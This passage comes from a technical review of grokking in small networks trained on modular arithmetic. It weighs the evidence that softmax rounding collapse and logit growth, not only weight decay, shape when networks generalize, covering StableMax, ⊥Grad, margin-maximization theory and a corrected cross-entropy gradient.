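The weight norm rose substantially in all of these runs, so grokking requires neither a falling weight norm nor weight decay. This rules out the simplest form of the selection claim, but not the version in which some other bias can favour the generalizing solution.

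Prieto and colleagues also found that a few frequencies dominated the output weights of a network that had grokked addition with StableMax, much as in the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay. Prieto and colleagues call these "very superficial results", which is fair, because sparse output weights don't prove that the network uses the full trigonometric method or that it has removed its memorizing circuit. But the weights do suggest that networks can reach this kind of solution without weight decay.

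### What else StableMax changes

StableMax changes the loss function, so it would train a different network even on a computer with unlimited precision. Results with StableMax therefore don't show that rounding was the only thing stopping the network from grokking. Prieto and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they say that StableMax supports their hypothesis that "gradient descent leads to grokking by default, unless this is stopped by SC", where SC is softmax collapse.

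To see how different, suppose that the logits are c, −c and −c, with the first answer correct, and let c grow. The wrong answers' scores add up to 2/(1 + c), and the correct answer's score is 1 + c. The two losses are then

cross-entropy = log(1 + 2e^(−2c)), or about 2e^(−2c)

StableMax loss = log(1 + 2/(1 + c)²), or about 2/c² when c is large

| Logits | Cross-entropy | StableMax loss |
|---|---|---|
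| 1, −1, −1 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 9, −9, −9 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.020 |
| 18, −18, −18 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0055 |
| 90, −90, −90 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | 0.00024 |

Softmax cross-entropy falls exponentially as the logit scale c grows, while the StableMax loss falls only as 1/c². StableMax therefore solves the rounding problem for most purposes. In float32, the example collapses at c ≈ 8.7 with the softmax and at c ≈ 5,800 with StableMax. However, switching to StableMax also changes three other things.

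StableMax makes scaling up the logits a much less effective way to lower the loss. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, a 1% increase in scale cuts cross-entropy by 16% but the StableMax loss by only 1.8%. A network trained with StableMax therefore has relatively more to gain from changing what it computes. So StableMax could work by reducing naïve loss minimization, the problem at issue in the logit-growth claim, even if rounding never mattered.

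Confident examples also keep much more of their influence with StableMax. When an example's logits go from 9, −9 and −9 to 18, −18 and −18, the gradient on its correct logit shrinks by a factor of about 66 million with softmax cross-entropy, but only about seven with StableMax. Nearly all examples therefore contribute to training with StableMax, whereas the least confident ones dominate with softmax cross-entropy. This could easily affect which solution the network finds.

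Finally, StableMax depends on the actual values of the logits, while the softmax depends only on the differences between them. The logits 18, 0 and 0 give the same softmax cross-entropy as 9, −9 and −9, but five times the StableMax loss. If some wrong answers have positive logits, scaling up the logits can't bring the StableMax loss to zero, because the wrong answers' scores grow in proportion to the correct answer's.

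That last point probably matters in practice. The trigonometric method gives about half of the wrong answers a positive logit. With five equally strong frequencies modulo 113, scaling the logits can lower the loss only to 2.7, by a rough estimate. In Prieto and colleagues' plot of the training and test losses for a StableMax run that grokked, the loss axis runs from about 2.5 to 6. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.7. So this network seems to have generalized with a loss far from zero, and it may have reached the point where larger logits brought almost no benefit. Its gradients would also have been far too large for Adam's ε to interfere.

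Logits still get large with StableMax. When Barron and colleagues used it with λ = 1, they measured margins from about 2,300 to more than 21,000. If StableMax helps with logit growth, it does so by making large logits less harmful to learning.

### Other ways to avoid collapse

If preventing collapse were enough, other ways of doing it should work as well as StableMax. Prieto and colleagues tried two that didn't.

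The first was to divide the logits by a temperature of 100,000 before the softmax. This only postponed collapse, and the network didn't grok. In the three-answer example, a temperature that high raises the float32 threshold from c ≈ 8.7 to c ≈ 870,000, far above StableMax's threshold of 5,800. The temperature should therefore have worked better than StableMax if all that mattered was how large the logits can get before rounding causes collapse.

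The temperature doesn't change the shape of the loss. Nothing in this experiment limits the weights, so the network can grow its logits until they cancel out the temperature. Scaling them further then lowers cross-entropy as much as it would without the temperature. With three layers of weights and no bias terms, making the weights 46 times larger would be enough to cancel it out. This suggests that at least some of StableMax's success comes from its shape.

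The second was label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence. With a typical setting, the correct answer gets a target of about 0.9 and the other answers share the rest equally. Modulo 113, the loss would then be lowest at a margin of 2.2, so lowering it doesn't require ever-larger logits, and collapse never happens. The network generalized only partially.

This is a problem for both parts of the stabilizer account, since label smoothing deals with rounding and with unlimited logit growth. Prieto and colleagues answer that label smoothing introduces a bias of its own, and they are probably right. Its loss is lowest when all the wrong answers have equal logits, and a circuit built from a few cosines can't produce them, because it gives some wrong answers much higher logits than others. But StableMax also changes the loss, so it could introduce a bias too,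 one that helps generalization rather than blocking it.

Two other changes that did work suggest that rounding is only part of the explanation. Prieto and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the logits to the ordinary cross-entropy, and the network grokked without any other regularization. It also grokked when they replaced the exponential in the softmax with 1 + x + x²/2, after subtracting the smallest logit so that x was never negative. They note that this subtraction has a side effect similar to that of the logit penalty.

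The plots of these two runs cover 4,000 epochs, while the StableMax plots cover 80,000. If the learning rates were similar, discouraging large logits produced grokking much faster than StableMax, which lets logits grow. We would expect this if rounding determines whether the network ever generalizes and logit growth determines how long it takes.

Prieto and colleagues test the second half of that idea more directly with ⊥Grad, which blocks the part of each update that only rescales the weights. Barron and colleagues have since tested the first half by keeping cross-entropy unchanged and correcting only the rounding.

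## Removing the gradient component that only scales the logits

⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad") blocks most of the logit growth that follows memorization and leaves the loss function unchanged. If that growth causes the grokking delay, ⊥Grad should nearly eliminate the delay, even without weight decay.

### Naïve loss minimization

Prieto and colleagues define a direction of naïve loss minimization as a change to the weights that lowers the training loss while multiplying every logit, on every input, by the same number greater than 1. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a number c > 1 is such a change, because it multiplies the logits by c^L. A network with this property is called homogeneous of degree L.

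Scaling also multiplies the gaps between the correct logit and the others by c^L. If an example is classified correctly, all its gaps are positive, so scaling widens them and lowers the loss. A misclassified example has at least one negative gap, which scaling makes more negative. Scaling therefore reliably lowers the loss only once the network has fitted its whole training set, which is when the grokking delay begins.

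Bias terms break this rule, but enlarging only the output layer still scales the logits in all the networks that Prieto and colleagues studied.

To find out how much of training goes into scaling the logits, they measured the cosine similarity between the updates and the direction that only scales the logits, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity rose quickly after the networks fitted their training sets, and reached 0.9 in the output layers. Networks with and without bias terms behaved much the same. In a one-layer transformer, the alignment was strongest in the first and last weight matrices.

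An update of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the weights still has a perpendicular component of length √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44. Losing about half of each step can't explain a delay of thousands of steps, so most of the harm must come from how scaling the logits affects later updates. When the margin grows from 5 to 15, the gradient on the correct logit shrinks about 22,000-fold. Adam compensates for most of this shrinkage, but larger weights still lower its effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the weights.

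### Training with ⊥Grad

⊥Grad subtracts from the gradient ∇ the part that is parallel to the current weights, and uses what is left:

∇⊥ = ∇ − (θ·∇ / θ·θ) θ

θ ← θ − η∇⊥

Prieto and colleagues proved that a small enough step of this kind lowers the loss unless ∇⊥ is zero. They combined the rule with both gradient descent and AdamW, and set weight decay to zero.

With the gradient descent version, a one-layer transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. Networks in this setting usually make no progress on the test set without weight decay. A network with two hidden layers also learned addition quickly, and its training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time.

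Prieto and colleagues then compared ⊥Grad with a range of weight decay strengths on the addition task. Stronger decay shortened the delay up to a point, but a multiplier of 8 kept the network from generalizing fully. Even at the best strength, networks trained with decay generalized more slowly than with ⊥Grad, and they still fitted their training sets before they generalized.

A plot of the paths that different networks take through weight space suggests why. With or without weight decay, gradient descent first lowers the training loss while the test loss rises. With weight decay, both losses later fall, whereas with ⊥Grad both fall from the start. So the early memorization looks like an unnecessary step that weight decay corrects only later. This is good evidence for the logit-growth claim. Rounding alone doesn't explain the difference, because the networks with well-chosen weight decay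 also kept learning but still generalized late.

⊥Grad also changes the size of the steps. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, points out that the method of Prieto and colleagues works on each layer separately and then rescales the remaining gradient to its original length, which their published formula leaves out. When the cosine similarity between the gradient and the removed direction is 0.9, rescaling makes the useful part of the step 2.3 times longer, and at 0.99 it makes it seven times longer. Some of the speed could therefore come from an effectively higher learning rate, at least with gradient descent. Adam would cancel out a constant factor.

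Hedges trained image classifiers with and without the stretching, using ten seeds, and found no significant difference in performance. This is mildly reassuring, but those networks trained for only 100 epochs on ordinary photographs, and Hedges warns against drawing strong conclusions from the result. The obvious control is to run the grokking tasks without the stretching.

### How constant the weight norm stays

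Because ∇⊥ is perpendicular to the weights, Pythagoras' theorem gives the norm after a step, as Mai (2026), in *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, notes:

‖θ − η∇⊥‖² = ‖θ‖² + η²‖∇⊥‖²

So the norm never shrinks, and each step increases it by only a second-order amount. If every step is 1% as long as the weight vector, the norm grows by 2% over 400 steps but nearly triples over 20,000.

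Hedges derives a bound on the sum of the squared steps for a loss with a smooth enough gradient and a small enough learning rate η. Without the gradient component that only scales the logits, this bound implies that the squared norm can rise by at most 2η times the starting loss over the whole of training. Random guessing modulo 113 gives a loss of 4.7, so with η = 0.1 the squared norm would rise by less than 1.

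Adam weakens the constraint because it divides each weight's gradient by a different number, so an update that starts out perpendicular to the weights usually doesn't stay perpendicular. Mai fed the projected gradient into Adam and found that, on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, the final weight norm was larger than with ordinary Adam. ⊥Grad therefore keeps the norm nearly constant in short runs with gradient descent, but doesn't guarantee this in general.

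### The main roles of weight decay

From these experiments, Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay mainly serves to prevent floating-point errors and naïve loss minimization. It pulls the weights straight back towards zero, exactly opposite to the direction that scaling pushes them. On this view, that would explain why weight decay reliably produces grokking.

"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" explains why weight decay works more slowly than ⊥Grad. Early in training, scaling up the logits reduces the cross-entropy by more than it increases the L2 penalty, so the logits keep growing. Once the two effects balance, only updates that change what the network computes lower the total loss, and training behaves much as it does with ⊥Grad.

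Prieto and colleagues' plot of the two losses supports this, but it also supports the regularizer account. The cross-entropy first falls while the L2 penalty rises, and later both fall together. For both to fall, the network must be getting larger margins from smaller weights. This increase in efficiency happens during the phase in which, according to them, weight decay only holds back the scaling.

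### Why a fixed norm still rewards efficiency

A more general reason to doubt that ⊥Grad separates the two accounts comes from reasoning about the loss, not from an experiment.

Holding the norm constant is itself a constraint on the norm. A network under that constraint can't lower its loss by growing, so it has to get more margin out of the same amount of weight. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use a quantity that makes this precise. For a loss 𝓛 that adds up exp(−margin) over the training examples, they define a smoothed margin

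γ̃ = log(1/𝓛) / ‖θ‖^L

Cross-entropy is almost the same as this loss once the margins are large. If the norm is fixed, the denominator of γ̃ is constant, so lowering the loss is equivalent to raising γ̃. Lyu and Li also give a version that divides by each layer's norm, so the argument still holds when ⊥Grad is applied layer by layer.

This is very close to what Varma and colleagues call efficiency. In their simulation, the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm of the generalizing circuit to produce the same logit. Suppose that a network answers questions modulo 113 with one of these circuits, and that all its wrong answers have a logit of 0:

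| Circuit | Squared norm | Correct logit | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizing | 39 | 9 | 0.014 |
| Memorizing, at the same norm | 39 | 3.9 | 1.17 |
| Memorizing, free to grow | 156 | 9 | 0.014 |

At the same norm, the memorizing circuit has about 85 times the loss of the generalizing circuit, so gradient descent strongly favors replacing it. If the norm is free to grow, the memorizing circuit can match the lower loss by doubling its weights. Logit growth can thus delay the move to a more efficient solution, and stopping the growth restores the pressure to find one. On this argument, the selection claim and the logit-growth claim describe two aspects of the same process.

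The regularizer account must still drop the claim that a falling norm produces generalization, because ⊥Grad never shrinks the weights, at least with gradient descent. The margin per unit of norm matters instead. The argument also doesn't prove that the generalizing circuit prevails because it is more efficient, since ⊥Grad also keeps the gradient from fading. Truong's temperature experiments are better suited to that question.

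Mai's experiments with wrong labels suggest that ⊥Grad does act as a regularizer in some settings. Mai trained a small convolutional network on 500 digits, 30% of them mislabelled, using five seeds:

| | Adam | Adam with ⊥Grad |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 96.8% | 71.2% |
| Test accuracy | 52.2% | 69.0% |

The network with ⊥Grad fitted fewer of the wrong labels. Scaling the logits never changes a prediction, so we wouldn't expect removing only that scaling to lower training accuracy by a quarter. The constraint must have changed which function the network learned. The effect was limited, though. With 48,000 training examples, the gradient was already nearly perpendicular to the weights, so ⊥Grad had little to remove. A larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, eventually memorized the wrong labels anyway.

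### Margin maximization without weight decay

In exact arithmetic, gradient descent on cross-entropy favours efficient solutions even when nothing constrains the norm.

The relevant measure is the normalized margin, which is the smallest margin on any training example divided by ‖θ‖^L. In this literature, the margin is the correct logit minus the largest wrong one, which for 113 answers differs from the log-sum-exp version by at most 4.7. Scaling the weights multiplies the margin and ‖θ‖^L by the same factor, so the normalized margin does not change. It can increase only if the direction of the weight vector changes, meaning the proportions between the weights.

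The simplest case is a linear classifier trained on data that a straight boundary can separate. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry and colleagues proved that its weights grow forever, while their direction approaches the one with the largest margin per unit of norm. This is also the direction of the smallest weights that achieve a given margin, even though the classifier is trained without regularization.

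Lyu and Li extended much of this to homogeneous neural networks. They start once the loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, and split the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens the weight vector and a part that turns it. They prove that the smoothed margin never falls from then on, and that it rises whenever the vector turns. As the norm grows, the smoothed margin approaches the normalized margin.

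This process is very slow. The norm grows in proportion to (log t)^(1/L), where t is training time. In a three-layer network (L = 3), training for 100 million steps instead of 10,000 would make the weights only about 26% larger. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant learning rate, its normalized margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. It reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs when they instead raised the learning rate as the loss fell.

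In that faster run the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which implies margins of about 1,800. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, the ordinary cross-entropy calculation rounds to zero at a margin of 36.7, so in theory margin maximization can continue for a very long time after softmax collapse has ended it in practice. Prieto and colleagues accept Lyu and Li's result and argue that collapse cuts the process short.

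Weight decay favors the same kind of solution. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (2003) that, for linear models, the best regularized solution approaches the one with the largest margin as the regularization strength goes to zero. Wei and colleagues later proved the corresponding result for homogeneous networks.

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) studies modular addition in a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU. It proves that if the layer is wide enough, each neuron in every maximum-margin solution responds to a single frequency, much like the neurons in the trigonometric circuit that Nanda and colleagues found. Weights without this structure can also fit every pair, but with a smaller margin.

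The two accounts are therefore not complete rivals. Preventing collapse only lets training continue, so the stabilizer account must also explain why continued training would lead to a general rule. Margin maximization could explain this, but it is a preference for efficient solutions, which is the core of the regularizer account. It is also a good candidate for the slower, built-in bias that Varma and colleagues suggest to explain grokking without weight decay.

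The disagreement is over whether weight decay supplies most of the bias toward efficient solutions or mainly lets an existing bias take effect in a reasonable amount of time.

### Where the theorems stop

None of these theorems proves that a standard grokking network will generalize. Lyu and Li assume a homogeneous network, which rules out bias terms, although they saw the normalized margin rise in networks with biases too. For ReLU networks, their proof covers only gradient flow, an idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their proof doesn't cover Adam, the optimizer used in most grokking experiments.

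They also prove less than "margin maximization" suggests, because they show only that the direction of the weights approaches a KKT point, which meets the first-order conditions for the largest normalized margin. Such a point has the largest margin overall in a linear model, but in a deeper network it might be a poor solution that no small change would improve to first order. Gradient descent could therefore approach a memorizing solution and never leave it.

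The results about vanishing weight decay describe the best possible solution but don't show that training finds it. They also describe the limit as λ goes to zero, while grokking experiments often use λ = 1. At that strength, keeping the weights small reduces the margin somewhat, so the best solution may differ from the one in the limit.

Morwani and colleagues' result for modular addition applies to a training set that contains every pair, so there are no unseen pairs to generalize to. They also measure size with a norm that sums the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas weight decay uses squares. Their solution contains every frequency (56 for addition modulo 113), while the main network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five.

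Even a network that reached the largest margin on its training set might not generalize. Below the critical dataset size, memorizing takes a smaller weight norm than learning the general rule, so maximizing the margin should favour memorizing. If so, preventing collapse and training for longer wouldn't help the network generalize.

### Penalizing the logits directly

Prieto and colleagues' successful run with a logit penalty needed no weight decay and no change to the gradient. It may be the simplest support for the logit-growth claim, but the penalty could also have helped by changing which solution the network learns. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) shows that penalties of this kind can have that effect.

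They study linear classifiers with two classes and a loss of the form

(1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × penalty(z)

where α sets the strength of the penalty, for example z². Without the penalty, every example's loss keeps falling as its logit grows. With it, each example has a finite ideal logit, z*, and training tries to bring every example's logit close to z* instead of maximizing the smallest margin.

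The difference matters a great deal in one of their models. One of the d coordinates of each input always gives the correct class, and the others are random noise. If the number of training examples N is less than 2d, a classifier can use the noise to separate the training set. Maximizing the margin leads it to do so, and it then makes mistakes on new data.

A classifier that ignores the noise gives every example the same logit, so it can set all the logits to exactly z*. Beck and colleagues prove that no other classifier can do this when N is larger than d. The penalized classifier therefore ends with perfect test accuracy for any positive α. When α is small and N lies between d and 2d, the classifier groks, overfitting first and generalizing only later. The delay grows without limit as α approaches zero.

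In this model, the logit penalty stops the logits from growing and also replaces a solution that overfits with one that generalizes. Very weak weight decay would lead to the maximum-margin solution, which overfits here, while a very weak logit penalty leads to the solution that generalizes. Limiting the logits is therefore not always equivalent to preferring a small norm, and the solution with the largest margin per unit of norm doesn't always generalize.

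It is unclear how far this carries over to modular addition, because the model is linear and its clean result depends on one coordinate having no noise. Beck and colleagues also argue that the exact form of the penalty should matter little, and they include label smoothing as one such penalty. But in the grokking experiments, the penalty on the logits led to full generalization and label smoothing did not.

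This also complicates the explanation that label smoothing fails because it pushes all the wrong answers towards equal logits. Beck and colleagues show that any symmetric, convex logit penalty has the same kind of target. The two penalties may have differed only in strength, since a weaker one would allow larger differences among the wrong answers' logits. Comparing both over a range of strengths on the same network would test this.

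## Correcting the cross-entropy rounding error

The methods covered so far for avoiding collapse either change what the network is trained to do or only raise the margin at which collapse starts. Barron and colleagues instead keep the ordinary cross-entropy but compute it with a rearranged formula, so the gradient on the correct answer no longer rounds to zero. As in the precision tests, any consistent difference from standard training must therefore come from rounding, which makes the correction the cleanest available test of the rounding claim.

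### The rearranged gradient

There are two equivalent ways to write the gradient on the correct logit of an example with margin m:

standard: 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1

corrected: −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

At a margin of m = 20, e^(−m) is about 2.06 × 10⁻⁹. Adding this to 1 in float32 gives exactly 1, so both denominators round to 1. The standard formula then gives 1 − 1 = 0, but the corrected one gives −2.06 × 10⁻⁹, which is accurate to about seven digits.

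The correction works because float32 can store numbers as small as 10⁻³⁸, as long as they are not added to 1. The corrected gradient therefore stays nonzero up to a margin of about 88, like the gradients on the wrong answers. The limit is about the same in bf16, which has the same range as float32.

Barron and colleagues subtract the correct logit from each of the others, exponentiate the differences and add the results to get s. They then compute the loss, log(1 + s), with a library function that stays accurate when s is tiny. The correct logit affects the loss only through the differences, so its gradient is always minus the sum of the other logits' gradients.

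Maaz (2026) checked the repair in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, using up to 10,000 random inputs per test. The gradients of each softmax probability should add up to zero, but PyTorch's standard function failed this test in float64 on the logits 0 and 37, just past the threshold of 36.7. The first published version of the corrected code also failed, returning invalid gradients when all but one of the logits were effectively minus infinity, which wouldn't happen in ordinary grokking runs. Barron and colleagues have since fixed this. They say the flaw was never in the code behind their experiments, and suspect an AI agent introduced it while simplifying the code for publication.

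### Loss spikes after memorization

Rounding errors can stop a network from learning, and they can also cause slingshots, the sudden loss spikes that *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) first described.

Thilak and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with Adam and no weight decay, much as Power and colleagues had. The network fitted its training set by about step 300, and validation accuracy started to rise after step 100,000. In between, the norm of the output layer repeatedly grew quickly, then the loss spiked and the network got some training examples wrong, and then the norm levelled off. The network's internal features barely changed while the norm was growing but changed quickly at the spikes. Without regularization, they saw grokking "almost exclusively" when these cycles, called slingshots, began.

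They had no satisfactory explanation for the spikes and suspected the curvature of the loss. Liu and colleagues later traced them to rounding, by showing that the spikes disappear when only the loss calculation uses float64. Their explanation goes roughly like this:

1. Most training examples collapse, leaving only the tiny gradients on their wrong answers.
2. These unbalanced gradients push the average output weight and the average internal feature in opposite directions. Each makes the other grow faster.
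3. Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks, because the gradients have been tiny for many steps.
4. The growth eventually pushes some example's margin back below the threshold. Its correct-answer gradient suddenly returns, but Adam is still dividing by a number suited to much smaller gradients, so many weights jump at once.

Liu and colleagues estimate that the returning gradient is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, compared with a typical gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ just before the spike. With their settings, Adam would then move a weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁴. They measured a jump of about this size in the output layer, where the usual update before a spike was about 10⁻⁵. The jump makes the network's predictions nearly random for a while.

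The spikes could explain how Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97 with λ = 0, its test accuracy rose in jumps, one at each spike, and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. If the original run also had spikes, rounding errors may have helped it generalize, the opposite of what the rounding claim predicts.

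The evidence that networks need spikes to grok without decay is weaker. Thilak and colleagues removed the spikes by raising Adam's ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and the network then failed to generalize within 500,000 updates. But a larger ε also shrinks Adam's steps when gradients are small. For a gradient of 6 × 10⁻⁸, about the size at which float32 collapse begins, Adam takes 86% of a full step with the smaller ε and 0.6% with the larger one. The network may have failed simply because its weights had almost stopped changing. Training it with the corrected cross-entropy would remove the spikes without this side effect.

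### Corrected runs with weight decay

For their main comparison, Barron and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 31, using half of the 961 pairs. They ran AdamW for 10,000 epochs with λ = 1 and varied the loss function, the precision of the logits in the loss and Adam's ε. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸ and float32, the corrected networks averaged 100% test accuracy and the standard ones averaged 94%. The corrected networks also grokked faster on all five seeds.

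The table gives average test accuracy, with the average final margin in brackets. Each average covers three to five seeds.

| Loss calculation | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, bf16 | 100.0% (17.9) | 99.8% (27.4) | 98.9% (36.8) |
| Corrected, float32 | 100.0% (17.9) | 99.6% (27.4) | 99.0% (36.8) |
| Corrected, float64 | 100.0% (17.9) | 99.5% (27.4) | 99.0% (36.8) |
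| Standard, bf16 | 93.3% (5.1) | 94.9% (5.6) | 94.2% (5.8) |
| Standard, float32 | 94.3% (13.0) | 96.4% (15.1) | 96.5% (12.7) |
| Standard, float64 | 100.0% (17.9) | 100.0% (27.4) | 97.2% (30.1) |
| Zero-sum projection, float32 | 97.9% (17.0) | 48.9% (18.9) | 49.3% (18.9) |
| StableMax, float32 | 97.3% (3,200) | 95.6% (5,661) | 97.3% (6,313) |
| StableMax, float64 | 97.4% (3,170) | 96.7% (21,252) | 95.6% (2,322) |

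The correction removes almost all of the differences between precisions. Without it, the margin stops growing near the threshold in bf16, and in float32 the loss repeatedly spikes there. Even float64 is affected at the smallest ε, where the margin would otherwise settle at 36.8, just past the float64 threshold.

The gaps in accuracy are fairly small, though. The standard float32 result at the default ε has a standard deviation of 5.4 points across seeds, about as large as its gap to the corrected result. The standard networks' accuracy also keeps dropping and recovering, so their final accuracy depends partly on when training ended.

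The same pattern appeared on four tasks at ε = 10⁻¹²: addition modulo 31 and modulo 113 with λ = 1, and a² + b² and a³ + b modulo 97 with λ = 0.2. On all four, standard float32 training had loss spikes at the threshold, while the corrected networks reached 100% test accuracy in float32.

StableMax, the softmax replacement that grows linearly, did slightly worse than the corrected cross-entropy at every ε. Its accuracy was about the same in float32 and float64, so rounding probably doesn't explain the gap. With weight decay on, changing the shape of the loss seems to bring no benefit once the rounding is fixed. This doesn't settle whether the shape matters at λ = 0, where Prieto and colleagues' StableMax runs succeeded.

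Liu and colleagues' zero-sum projection subtracts the average logit gradient from each logit's gradient so that the gradients add up to zero again. This removes the spikes but restores only a small part of the missing gradient. With 31 possible answers, a collapsed example gets back 1/31, or about 3%, of the gradient on its correct logit. At the two smaller values of ε, the margin stopped near 19 and test accuracy ended below 50%.

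The standard float32 networks did much better than the projected ones, even though their collapsed examples had no gradient on the correct answer. This is probably because spikes and weight decay kept moving those examples back below the threshold, restoring their full gradient, while examples in the projected networks stayed above it. If so, lasting collapse does hurt generalization, in line with the rounding claim. But the projection also changes the gradients on the wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of collapse.

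### Where the margin settles

With λ = 1 and the default ε, the corrected networks' margins level off near 18. Barron and colleagues show that Adam's shrinking steps balance weight decay at this margin.

The weights stop moving when the two parts of the AdamW update cancel out:

a/(√v + ε) + λθ = 0

If the gradient g is steady, its running average a equals g, and √v equals |g|. The condition becomes

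|g|/(|g| + ε) = λ|θ|

The learning rate drops out. While |g| is much larger than ε, the left side is close to 1, so Adam keeps taking nearly full-length steps. Once |g| is much smaller than ε, the left side is about |g|/ε, and the balance requires

|g| ≈ ελ|θ|

After memorization, the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−m). Writing |g| as Ce^(−m), where C is a constant, and solving for the margin gives

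m ≈ log(1/ε) + log(C/(λ|θ|))

Barron and colleagues drop the second term, which leaves a predicted margin of log(1/ε). The predictions for the three values of ε are 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, close to the measured 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8.

They also tested the formula over a wider range of ε, using a variant of Adam called LaProp. Ordinary Adam has to square each gradient, and in float32 the square becomes too small to store at a margin of about 38. LaProp avoids this. With λ = 1, the margin levelled off at log(1/ε) for every positive ε. With ε = 0, it kept growing to about 81, where the gradients themselves became too small to store. With λ = 0, nothing balanced Adam's steps, and the margin kept rising past log(1/ε).

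In the full formula, making weight decay ten times weaker raises the margin by only log 10, or about 2.3, if the weights stay roughly the same size. The strength of decay therefore has little effect on how large the logits become, as long as it is not zero.

That small rise could still slow learning considerably. Raising the margin by 2.3 shrinks the gradient to a tenth of its size, and Adam no longer compensates for this once the gradient is well below ε, so the steps would be about ten times shorter. This could help explain why Xu found that the grokking delay was roughly inversely proportional to λ, if those networks reached this balance before they generalized.

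### Collapse despite weight decay

The balance point at the default ε is 18.4, which is above the 16.6 at which float32 collapse begins, so weight decay doesn't prevent collapse in this setting, even at λ = 1. Barron and colleagues' standard float32 networks repeatedly reached the threshold and still ended with an average test accuracy of 94%, compared with about 3% for guessing. In bf16, the final margins were close to the threshold of 5.5, and test accuracy was still 93% to 95%.

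This counts against the simple version of the rounding claim, that weight decay enables grokking by keeping the logits below the collapse threshold. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they explain why spikes are rare in practice. They argue that AdamW limits the size of each weight to about 1/λ, so margins should rarely pass the threshold. But with λ = 1, this limit allows every weight to be as large as 1, which is enough to produce a margin of 18.

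A weaker version of the claim fits the results better: weight decay makes collapse temporary rather than preventing it. After an example collapses, weight decay continues to shrink the weights, so the example eventually drops back below the threshold and its gradient returns. This would still stabilize training, and it could explain why networks trained with decay recover from collapse while those trained without it often stop learning.

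Rounding also doesn't explain the delay. The corrected networks, which had accurate gradients throughout, grokked sooner than the standard ones but still generalized late. Something other than rounding must delay generalization when weight decay is on.

Whether weight decay prevents collapse can also depend on ε, which many experimenters leave at its default. At ε = 10⁻⁷, the balance point is 16.1, just below the float32 threshold, and Barron and colleagues report that standard cross-entropy then settles without spikes.

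### Corrected runs without weight decay

Turning weight decay off makes the effect of rounding much larger. Barron and colleagues trained networks on a² + b² modulo 97 with λ = 0, ε = 10⁻¹⁶ and float32. The standard and corrected networks behaved almost identically at first, and both reached about 61% test accuracy. Around step 1,250, their margins reached the collapse threshold. The standard network's loss spiked and its test accuracy fell to 23%, while the corrected network's accuracy continued rising to 85%. On a³ + b modulo 97, a similar spike cut the standard network's accuracy from 60% to 21%.

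This comparison is the best evidence that rounding can ruin generalization in a network trained without weight decay. The two networks differ only in how they compute the same loss, and they begin to behave differently just when the rounding error appears. The comparison also shows that a network without decay can keep generalizing for some time while its logits grow.

But these networks were already well on their way to generalizing when they reached the threshold. Similarly, when Prieto and colleagues trained networks without decay on 60% or 70% of the pairs, test accuracy began to rise before collapse stopped it. In the classic grokking experiment, a network without decay is still at chance when its examples collapse, and getting a network to start generalizing is harder than preserving progress it has already made.

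The corrected network also fell short of what is possible on this task, according to Doshi, He and colleagues (2024). In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, they propose that standard networks can reach 100% test accuracy on any modular polynomial of the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), where h, g₁ and g₂ are functions of a single number. Both a² + b² and a³ + b have this form. Their two-layer networks reached 100% on three other polynomials of this form, modulo 97 and modulo 23, when trained on half of the pairs with squared error and a weight decay of 5.

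Barron and colleagues' corrected networks reached 100% on a² + b² when λ was 0.2 and 85% when it was 0. Neither network had the rounding error, but the 15-point difference can't be credited to weight decay alone because the runs also differed in ε, which was 10⁻¹² with decay and 10⁻¹⁶ without it. The smaller ε lets Adam take nearly full-length steps up to a much higher margin, which might help the network continue learning or might hurt by making the logits grow faster. Weight decay probably contributes something here beyond preventing rounding errors, but confirming this would take two runs with the same ε.

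### When spikes help and when they hurt

Spikes accompanied better accuracy in the division runs but destroyed most of the accuracy on a² + b². Barron and colleagues think the difference depends on what controls the weight norm.

Spikes can help when a network has no weight decay but uses LayerNorm before its output layer. LayerNorm rescales each example's activations to a standard size, so enlarging the weights that come before it leaves the logits unchanged but lowers those weights' effective learning rate. Each spike enlarges the weights, so it acts like an unintended cut in the learning rate.

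Weight decay already controls the norm, so with decay on, the spikes only interrupt learning. The networks trained on a² + b² had neither LayerNorm nor weight decay, and a single spike did lasting damage.

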